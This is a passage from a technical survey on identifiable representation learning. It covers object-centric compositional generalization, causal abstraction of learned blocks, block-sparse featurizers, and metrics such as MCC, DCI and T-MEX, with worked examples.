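The result covers only the decoder. An encoder trained on the old combinations may infer the wrong blocks from an image of a new combination, even though the decoder can render that image. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, address this with an extra loss. They encode two training images, exchange some of the blocks, decode the result and train the encoder to recover the blocks from the new image. Their theorem assumes that each pixel depends on at most one object at a time, a condition from *Provably Learning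 Object-Centric Representations* (2023) that is stricter than additivity.

They tested the idea on Slot Attention, a widely used model that gives each object in an image its own block, called a slot. In the training images, the properties of the two objects were closely related, and the test images broke that relation. For familiar combinations, R² was 0.99 in every version. The table shows R² for new combinations.

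| Version of Slot Attention | Recovery of the objects' factors | Reconstruction of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder and extra loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, without random starting values for slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The additive decoder alone barely helped, because the encoder still failed on new combinations.

These images contained no overlapping objects, and additivity fails when objects overlap. If the blue ball moves in front of the red one, the red ball's block stays the same but some of its pixels disappear, which no sum of separate images can produce. Practical models such as Slot Attention handle overlap with masks, which assign each pixel a weight for every object. The weights must add up to 1, so each depends on all the blocks and the decoder is no longer additive. Wiedemer and colleagues made the decoder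 additive by computing each mask separately, which works for their images but gives up the standard way of modelling overlap.

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, allow objects to interact, provided that parts of different objects interact in simpler ways than parts of the same object. Their most general theorem covers decoders of the form

f(z) = Σ_B f_B(z_B) + terms such as c·z1·z4,

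where z1 and z4 belong to different objects and c is a fixed image. The extra terms are polynomials of degree at most two. Recombination still works because a polynomial's values in any small region determine it everywhere, so the learner can work out from the training combinations how two objects would interact in a new one. Occlusion remains outside the theorem, since a pixel that switches abruptly from one object to another is not a low-degree polynomial of their positions.

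Brady and colleagues train a transformer, penalizing its decoder when a pixel draws on several slots and also penalizing the amount of information in the code. On CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes in which objects reflect one another, the two penalties raised a score for how far each pixel depends on a single slot from 54.8% to 83.8%. The information penalty alone raised it to 80.3%, so it accounts for most of the gain. Slot Attention with a decoder that renders each slot separately scored 95.3%, but such decoders cannot reproduce the reflections. Brady and colleagues measured only how well the model separates objects, not whether it handles new combinations.

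*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) benchmarks encoders with and without object slots on questions about images with unseen combinations of object properties. Encoders with slots did better in the harder tests and with fewer training images. Those without slots did better only in the easier tests, and usually needed much more computation in the network that answers the questions.

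### Whether an edit keeps its meaning

Suppose two laboratories recover the same blocks, but their values differ by an unknown invertible map within each block. In the first laboratory's representation, setting the first block to a certain value moves the red ball to the left edge. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask whether this edit has a counterpart with the same meaning in the second laboratory's representation.

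Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. Here the detailed model's variables are the learned numbers, and the simple model's variables are concepts that people understand, such as "horizontal position of the red ball". Each concept is a function of one block. We can predict the effect of an edit in two ways. We can set a block in the detailed model, let the other variables update, and then compute the concepts. Or we can compute the concept value that the edit corresponds to, set the concept to that value in the simple model, and let the other concepts update. The simple model is a valid abstraction if both ways give the same result for every edit of whole blocks.

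Now let T be any invertible map from the old learned numbers to new ones. Zaghw and colleagues prove that every abstraction built on the blocks survives the change if and only if

T = σ∘D,

where D applies an invertible map within each block and σ then permutes the coordinates. The permutation may even scatter a block's coordinates among those of other blocks, as long as we keep track of where they went.

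- *Maps of this form preserve every abstraction.* An edit that set block b to a fixed value i now sets the block's new coordinates to D_b(i), which is also fixed. To read the concept, undo D_b and apply the old formula.
- *No other map does.* Consider the abstraction whose concepts are simply the complete values of the blocks. If it survives, each old block is a function of one new block. These functions are invertible because T is, so T has the stated form.

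Block recovery, whether from additive decoders or independent subspace analysis, leaves only maps of this form. The usual result for classifiers is agreement up to a full matrix, which is not enough because the matrix may mix blocks.

A two-variable example shows what goes wrong when blocks mix. Let X1 and X2 be bits, each a block and a concept of its own. Write ⊕ for exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The new coordinates are

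(Y1, Y2) = (X1 ⊕ X2, X2).

Setting X1 to 0 leaves X2 unchanged, so afterwards Y1 = 0 ⊕ X2 = Y2. In the new coordinates, this edit copies Y2 into Y1 instead of setting a variable to a constant. Conversely, setting Y1 to 0 makes X1 equal to X2. The two concepts also no longer have separate blocks, because computing X1 requires both Y1 and Y2.

A particular abstraction can fare better. Take four bits with blocks {X1, X2} and {X3, X4}, and let the concepts be X1 ⊕ X2 and X3 ⊕ X4, which record whether the two bits of each block differ. The map

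(Y1, Y2, Y3, Y4) = (X1 ⊕ X3, X2 ⊕ X3, X3, X4)

mixes the blocks. But X3 enters both Y1 and Y2 and cancels, so Y1 ⊕ Y2 = X1 ⊕ X2. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), and both concepts equal 1 before and after.

Zaghw and colleagues count this abstraction as preserved, but only the formulas for reading the concepts carry over unchanged. The edit that set (X1, X2) to (1, 0) now sets (Y1, Y2) to (1, 0) if Y3 = 0 and to (0, 1) if Y3 = 1. Both pairs give the concept its intended value, but the edit now depends on the other block, as in the example with two bits. If an abstraction used X1 alone, its formula for reading the concept would change too, because computing X1 now requires Y3 as well.

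### Transferring edits between autoencoders

Zaghw and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. Each observation is a vector of 10 numbers, the sum of two nonlinear functions, one of the factors s1 and u1 and the other of s2 and u2. The concepts are s1 and s2. They trained one reference autoencoder and ten others, all with additive decoders and two blocks of two numbers each, and kept those whose reconstruction error was at most 1% of the variance in the data. The reference and four of the others passed, and the other six had errors of about 10%.

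For the reference model, they used labelled examples to fit a linear formula that predicts each concept from its block. To set s1 to a new value, they moved the block to the nearest point where the formula gives that value. They then used linear maps to convert the edited block into each of the other models' coordinates, fitting each map to the two models' codes for the same observations. They decoded the result and compared it with the observation the true process would have produced if only s1 had changed.

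| | Reconstruction error | Error after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.73% | 0.74% |
| Four other models | 0.78–0.79% | 0.93–1.19% |

Transferring an edit therefore reduced accuracy only slightly. The linear maps worked even though the theorem on additive decoders allows any invertible map within a block, so training must have favoured simple maps. The test was also easy, because the architecture matched the process that generated the data, the labels identified the concepts, and the comparison excluded the models that failed to learn.

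Moving to the nearest point is also riskier than it appears from these numbers. Many points in a block share the same s1 but differ in u1, so the nearest point with the desired s1 may have a different u1. Suppose the learned block is (s1 + u1, u1). Raising s1 by 1 through the nearest-point rule adds 0.5 to the first coordinate and subtracts 0.5 from the second, so u1 falls by 0.5. If the learned block is (s1, u1), the same rule does not change u1. Both blocks are valid recoveries, so block recovery does not guarantee that editing one property leaves the others in its block unchanged.

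### Concepts that occupy several features

Sparse autoencoders, often used to study the inside of language and vision models, express a network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Steering, which changes this activity to alter the model's behaviour, often targets one feature at a time, but one concept may be split across several. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that such splitting is unavoidable when the reconstruction must be accurate and the concept spans more dimensions than the number of features that may be active together. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining similar features steers models better than selecting features by statistical criteria alone.

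*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) builds the groups into the method, using block-sparse featurizers that express the activity as a sum of contributions from a few blocks of directions. On synthetic data with known blocks, these featurizers recovered each block's contribution with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.53 for a standard sparse autoencoder. In DINOv3, a vision model, blocks of up to 16 dimensions used about three on average. As in independent subspace analysis on whitened data, the coordinates inside a block are determined only up to a rotation.

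Editing the whole block matters most when a concept traces a curve. Suppose a network stores the orientation θ of a line as the point (cos θ, sin θ). To turn the line from 0° to 90°, the point must move from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Raising only the second number to 1 gives (1, 1), which points to 45° and lies off the circle, where no real image would put it. If a second model stores the same circle rotated, the theorem on abstractions gives the matching edit as the rotated point. Fel and colleagues found a more complicated curve in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, where neurons that detect curves of different orientations all read from one block. The orientation traces loops in several planes, the first three of which hold 89% of the block's variance. An edit in only one plane would leave the others at the old orientation.

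All this assumes that the blocks are the right ones. Block-sparse featurizers are additive, but the theorem on additive decoders excludes them because each part is a linear function of its block, so sparsity has to separate the blocks instead. Fel and colleagues show that block sparsity suits activity of this kind, but their derivation takes the blocks as given, so the evidence that training finds them comes from experiments. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) reports groups that respond to unrelated parts of images, and uses annotated objects during training to help gather each concept into one group.

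A feature can also fail to activate on some inputs that contain its concept because a more specific feature already covers those inputs, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls absorption. If a "dog" feature also encodes that the picture shows an animal, then switching off the "animal" feature has no effect on pictures of dogs. The theorem on abstractions does not apply here, because the concept is not a function of the block being edited.

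## How is recovery measured, and what happens when the assumptions fail?

We can compute the map h only when we know the true factors, so researchers test recovery on simulated or labelled data and summarize the comparison with a score. In a review of 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA, Joshi and colleagues found that 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient, nine on R² and two on DCI. Each score suits a particular class of maps, and none of the three was designed for blocks.

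### What each score detects

The meaning of an R² score depends on the regression used to compute it. With linear regression, a score of 1 means the true factors are a linear function of the learned ones. With a flexible method such as kernel regression, which can fit curves, a score of 1 means only that the learned factors determine the true ones.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each learned number with one true factor, choosing the pairs that give the highest total correlation, and averages the absolute correlations. A score of 1 indicates recovery up to order, scale and shift. If the correlation compares ranks instead of values, any element-wise recovery also scores 1.

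DCI disentanglement trains a model to predict each factor and records how much the model relies on each learned number. Let p_ij be the share of learned number i's importance that goes to factor j. With d factors, number i scores

1 − H(p_i)/log d,

where H is the entropy of the shares. This is 1 if the number helps to predict one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The final score is an average over the learned numbers, weighted by their total importance.

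For the table, suppose the object's position (z1, z2) and hue (z3) are independent standard Gaussians and the importances for each factor add up to 1.

| Learned numbers | Blocks separated? | Linear R² | Flexible R² | MCC | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2z1, −z2, z3) | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (z1³, z2, z3) | Yes | 0.87 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| (z1 + z2, z1 − z2, z3) | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| (z1 + z3, z2, z1 − z3) | No | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

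The last two encoders have identical scores, but one recovers position and hue as blocks and the other mixes them. To tell them apart, we have to score each learned block against each true block. In the third row, the first two learned numbers explain all of position and none of hue. In the fourth, they explain half the variance of hue.

The scores become harder to interpret when the numbers of learned and true factors differ. MCC averages only over matched pairs, so an encoder that keeps one of ten independent factors and discards the rest still scores 1, while its R² averaged over all ten factors is 0.1. Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI disentanglement also tends to 1 in this case as the sample size grows.

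MCC can be too low when there are more learned numbers than factors. An encoder that stores an orientation θ as (cos θ, sin θ) loses no information, but neither number alone determines θ. In simulations with codes of this kind, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two learned numbers per factor to 0.65 with ten, while DCI correctly stayed near 1. But when every learned number was a linear mixture of all the factors, DCI rose from 0.42 with 1.5 numbers per factor to 0.80 with ten, although the factors were just as entangled.

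### Dependence that looks like leakage

The R² of a flexible regression that predicts the true block from the learned one tests whether the learned block contains all the information about the true block. Predicting the factors outside the block and looking for a low score can test whether the learned block contains only that information, but this fails when the factors depend on one another, as in the simulations with dependent content and style.

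Suppose that hue depends on horizontal position, z3 = a·z1 + e, where the noise e is independent of z1. An encoder that outputs an invertible function of z1 and ignores hue still predicts hue with

R² = a²·Var(z1) / (a²·Var(z1) + Var(e)).

If a = 1 and both variances are 1, the score is 0.5. If a = 3, it is 0.9.

The simulation in which Yao and colleagues adjusted for a learned confounder is a good test because we can calculate what a perfect encoder would score. The confounder has variance 1. One of the other two hidden factors equals three times the confounder plus noise of variance 3, and the other equals four times the confounder plus noise of variance 4. A perfect encoder therefore scores 9/12 = 0.75 and 16/20 = 0.80 on these factors, even though it recovers only the confounder. The well-trained encoder scored 0.752 and 0.800. A corrupted version, with the two factors mixed in, scored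 0.54 and 0.66, so choosing the encoder with the lowest scores outside the block would have selected the corrupted one.

In theory, by the argument about subspace identifiability, a perfect score inside a block of the right size would show that the block contains only content. But trained encoders score 0.98 or 0.99, and the simulation with correlated content factors showed that a block with such a score can still contain style.

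Dependence also inflates MCC. Suppose that vertical position and hue have correlation ρ, and that an encoder outputs (z1, z2 + z3, z2 + z3). It has lost a factor, since nobody can recover both z2 and z3 from their sum. Joshi and colleagues calculate its score as

MCC = (1 + 2·√((1 + ρ)/2))/3.

The MCC is 0.80 for independent factors and 0.98 for ρ = 0.9. Calculations by Joshi and colleagues show that MCC approaches 1 for a linear mixture within a block only as the correlation becomes perfect, whereas Yao and colleagues state that it reaches 1 for any such mixture.

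### The T-MEX score

Yao and colleagues propose T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity), a score that removes the effect of dependence by conditioning on the other factors. Computing it takes four steps.

1. From the identifiability theorem, write down a table V with a row for each true factor and a column for each learned block. An entry is 1 if the block should depend on the factor and 0 if it should not.
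2. For each entry, test whether the learned block is independent of the factor once all the other true factors are known.
3. Write the results in a second table, with 1 wherever the test rejects independence.
4. Count the entries in which the two tables disagree.

If an encoder outputs z1³, fixing z1 fixes the output, so the output cannot then vary with hue, however strongly hue and position are correlated. The test can also detect an encoder that rotates position by an angle equal to the hue, which no regression of hue on learned position would detect.

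Even a perfect encoder does not always score 0, because tests make mistakes. Let α be the significance level, the highest rate at which a test finds a dependence that doesn't exist, and β its power, the lowest rate at which it finds one that does. If V has K ones and L zeros, the expected score of an encoder that matches the theory is at most

α·L + (1 − β)·K.

The one learned block should depend on one of the three factors and not on the other two. At level 0.05 and with full power, the bound on the average score is therefore 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. In the simulation with the confounder, the well-trained encoder came close to this, averaging 0.12 over 50 data sets of 4,096 samples. The barely trained encoder averaged 1.18, and the corrupted one scored 2 every time. The bound assumes a fresh sample for each test. For many tests on one sample, Yao and colleagues recommend a correction for multiple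 testing.

T-MEX tests whether the learned block depends on the right factors, but not whether it determines them. An encoder that outputs |z1| gets a perfect score of 0 in theory even though it loses the sign of z1, so T-MEX needs to be reported alongside a flexible R². T-MEX also counts every mismatch between the expected and detected dependencies equally, however weak the dependence. No trained encoder is perfect, so with enough samples a powerful test will reject independence even if the leakage is too small to matter. And if one factor is an exact function of another, as resistance is of temperature in a circuit, fixing one fixes the other, and the test can find no dependence on either.

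T-MEX's largest limitation is that it requires the true value of every factor in the tests, which is available in a simulation but not in a collection of photographs. For the ant videos, the known treatment and the labelled behaviour were enough.

### Scores for pure noise

Small samples distort the scores even when the factors are independent. Joshi and colleagues scored random numbers unrelated to the true factors. With half as many of these numbers per sample as there were samples, the MCC reached 0.83.

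MCC searches for the best match for each factor, so chance correlations can inflate it. In a sample of size n, the correlation between two unrelated variables typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, and the largest of m such correlations is about √(2·log m / n). The inflation comes mainly from having few samples. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the ratio m/n controls it and advise against MCC when the ratio exceeds 0.1, but their formula gives different values at the same ratio. With 10 learned numbers and 20 samples it gives 0.48, and with 4,096 numbers and 8,192 samples it gives 0.05. For a language model with 4,096 numbers in its representation and 300 labelled texts, noise would score about 0.24.

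They also recommend computing the same score for a random encoder with the same m and n and reporting both, and this advice holds in any case. R² on held-out samples stayed near 0 for noise throughout, because chance patterns fitted by a regression don't help it predict new samples.

### Nearly equal distributions

Under the diversity condition, classifiers or language models with identical label probabilities have representations that agree up to multiplication by a matrix. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) ask whether the representations still agree approximately when the probabilities are only nearly identical.

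They first measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two models assign to the same label. Training with the cross-entropy loss reduces the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. They prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to relating their representations.

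A small version of the counterexample has four labels and two-dimensional representations. Each photograph's representation is a unit vector, and each label vector has length ρ and points in the same direction as the representations of that label's photographs.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model a | Right | Up | Left | Down |
| Model b | Right | Left | Up | Down |

In model a, the vectors for cats and foxes point in opposite directions, and any linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite. In model b they are at right angles, so no matrix converts model a's representation into model b's.

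The probabilities hardly differ. For a photograph of a cat, the scores before normalisation are ρ for cat, 0 for the two labels at right angles to it, and −ρ for the opposite one. Both models give "cat" the same probability and disagree only about dog and fox, which are both very unlikely. The KL divergence is

ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ)),

which is 0.033 for ρ = 5 and 0.0005 for ρ = 10. The average canonical correlation between the representations is 0.5 for every ρ. In the simulation of Nielsen and colleagues, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as ρ grew from 3 to 18, and the average correlation never rose above 0.001.

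Similar rearrangements occur in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations. In one network, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the average canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This pair shows that equally good models can have different representations. It does not show that models with nearly identical distributions can, because the KL divergence between the two was 1.13, which is not small.

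To get a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues define a distance between two models that also counts unlikely labels. For each label, they divide its log probability by how much its log odds against a reference label vary between inputs. They measure how much the difference between the two models' results varies, and take the largest value over labels. The main part of the distance also includes a similar comparison with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged. If the distance is at most ε and the representations have M dimensions, the dissimilarity between the two models' representations is at most 2Mε. Dissimilarity ranges from 0 to 1 and is measured after a linear transformation that the label vectors determine.

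The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 when M = 2 and 0.00065 when M = 768. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55. In simulations with two-dimensional inputs, wider networks had smaller distances and more similar representations, but the theorem doesn't explain this tendency.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replace this distance with a simpler one. Logits are the scores before normalisation, shifted to average zero over the labels. The logit distance d is the root mean square, over inputs, of the length of the difference between the two models' logit vectors. The average canonical correlation is then at least

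1 − d²/(M·μ),

where μ is the variance of the logits in the least variable of the M directions they span. In the example with four labels, d = √2·ρ, so the distance grows as the KL divergence vanishes.

A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance d if neither model gives any label a probability below some τ, because d² is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000 and the multiplier is at least 23 million, so the limit is useless in practice. This matters for distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher", usually by minimising the KL divergence. In distillation experiments, students that matched the teacher's logits kept more of its linear structure than students trained on KL divergence, including the human-interpretable concepts that linear probes could read from it.

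### Mixing functions that almost fit the assumptions

Assumptions about the mixing function f can also hold only approximately. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) shows that some, but not all, guarantees still hold in this case.

Guarantees for piecewise linear mixing are fragile. If the factors are Gaussian and f is piecewise linear, the data determine the factors up to a linear map. But piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. For example, they can approximate a rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the centre, which leaves the distribution of two independent standard Gaussians unchanged. The approximation therefore produces almost the same data as no mixing, and telling the two apart could take an enormous sample. Polynomial mixing has the same weakness.

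Buchholz and Schölkopf tested this case by starting a variational autoencoder's encoder and decoder at the true solution. Training moved them away from it to a simple rotation of the data. A better optimiser would not have helped, because the signal in the data was too weak to overcome the method's bias toward simple maps.

Recovery is better if f is close to a local isometry, meaning that it nearly preserves small distances and angles. The deviation from a local isometry is the difference between the Jacobian of f and the nearest rotation at each point, averaged over the factor space. When this deviation is small, the data determine the factors up to a linear map and a small error. If the factors are also independent and non-Gaussian, the learner can approximately undo the linear map. Local isometries are a narrow class, but they are hard to imitate, which makes the guarantee robust. The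 result does not cover finite samples or factors that are only roughly independent.

### Noise that depends on the factors

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, study a different violation, in which the observation is x = g(z, ε) and the noise ε depends on the hidden factor z. In their example, z is the state of a patient's lung cancer and x is a chest X-ray. The image also depends on how deeply the patient breathed in (ε), which may depend on the disease.

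Earlier theorems for such noise split the observation into three parts, x_a, x_b and x_c, and assume they are independent given z. Breathing affects the whole image, so this assumption fails. The argument is easiest to follow when z has finitely many states.

1. Let A be the matrix whose columns list the probabilities of the values of x_a in each state. Let D be the diagonal matrix with the probability of one particular value of x_b in each state.
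2. If the three parts were independent given z, a matrix that we can compute from the observed data would equal ADA⁻¹. Its eigenvalues are the entries of D, and if they all differ, they tell the states apart.
3. Dependence between the parts adds a perturbation. If its size is at most P, each eigenvalue moves by at most κP, where κ ≥ 1 measures how close A is to being singular.
4. The states stay distinguishable as long as P is less than the smallest gap between eigenvalues divided by 2κ, with a small safety margin.

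If a shadow appears in 20% of healthy lungs and 80% of diseased ones, the gap is 0.6. With κ = 2, the perturbation must stay below 0.15.

Below this threshold, the theorem gives exact recovery of z up to an invertible function, with no leakage from the noise. The paper calls this subspace identifiability, but it is stronger than the property of the same name in the domain adaptation work, where the learned block could contain extra information.

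Above the threshold, the distance between the learned factors and the nearest invertible function of the true ones is at most

(κP + κ̂P̂)/c,

where κ̂ and P̂ belong to the learned model and c measures how strongly the distribution of x_b responds to changes in z. This bound covers the factors only as a whole. To recover single factors exactly, Li and colleagues add independence and a sparsity condition like the one for microphones and speakers. They leave approximate recovery of single factors to future work, so beyond the threshold no individual learned number has a guarantee.

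The exact result fits discrete states better than the continuous factors the paper assumes. If z varies continuously and the probability of x_b changes smoothly with it, the eigenvalues fill an interval and the smallest gap is zero, so no perturbation is small enough. A user also can't check whether a data set is above or below the threshold, because κ and P depend on the hidden factors. In simulations, the method recovered the factors better than five existing methods in both regimes, which supports modelling the noise but does not test where the threshold lies.

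### Discrete factors, hidden objects and unfinished training

Most proofs in this field differentiate with respect to the factors, so they don't apply when a factor is discrete, such as a class or a word. Discrete factors can also make the objective favour an encoder that stores unshared information. Suppose that two views share only the object's class, which has seven values. An encoder that depends only on the class has at most seven distinct output values. Its entropy is minus infinity, as it is for an encoder with too many output dimensions, so the exact minimiser must also store something that the views don't share. The smoothed entropy used in contrastive learning reduces this problem. The analysis of metrics by Joshi and colleagues also leaves out discrete factors, so the metrics haven't been systematically checked for this case.

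Nearly all the theorems assume that f loses no information. If the blue ball completely hides the red one in a tenth of the photographs, and the red ball's position in those photographs is unpredictable, no encoder that sees one photograph at a time can reach an R² much above 0.9 for the red ball. Noise has a similar effect. If x = z + ε, where z and ε are independent Gaussians with variance 1, the best possible prediction of z from x explains half its variance, even when the model is known exactly. A low score in such cases doesn't show that the method failed. The fair comparison is with the best possible score from the same observations, which a simulation can provide.

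Training can also stop short of the solution that a theorem describes. After 51 training steps, Yao and colleagues' encoder predicted its intended factor with an R² of 0.67, and the two other hidden factors with 0.83 and 0.87. A simulation that satisfies every assumption helps to find the cause of such a failure. If recovery fails there too, the cause is the sample, the optimiser or the network. Starting training at the true solution narrows this down further. If the encoder stays there, the optimiser had failed to find the solution. If it drifts away, as the autoencoder of Buchholz and Schölkopf did, more training will not help.
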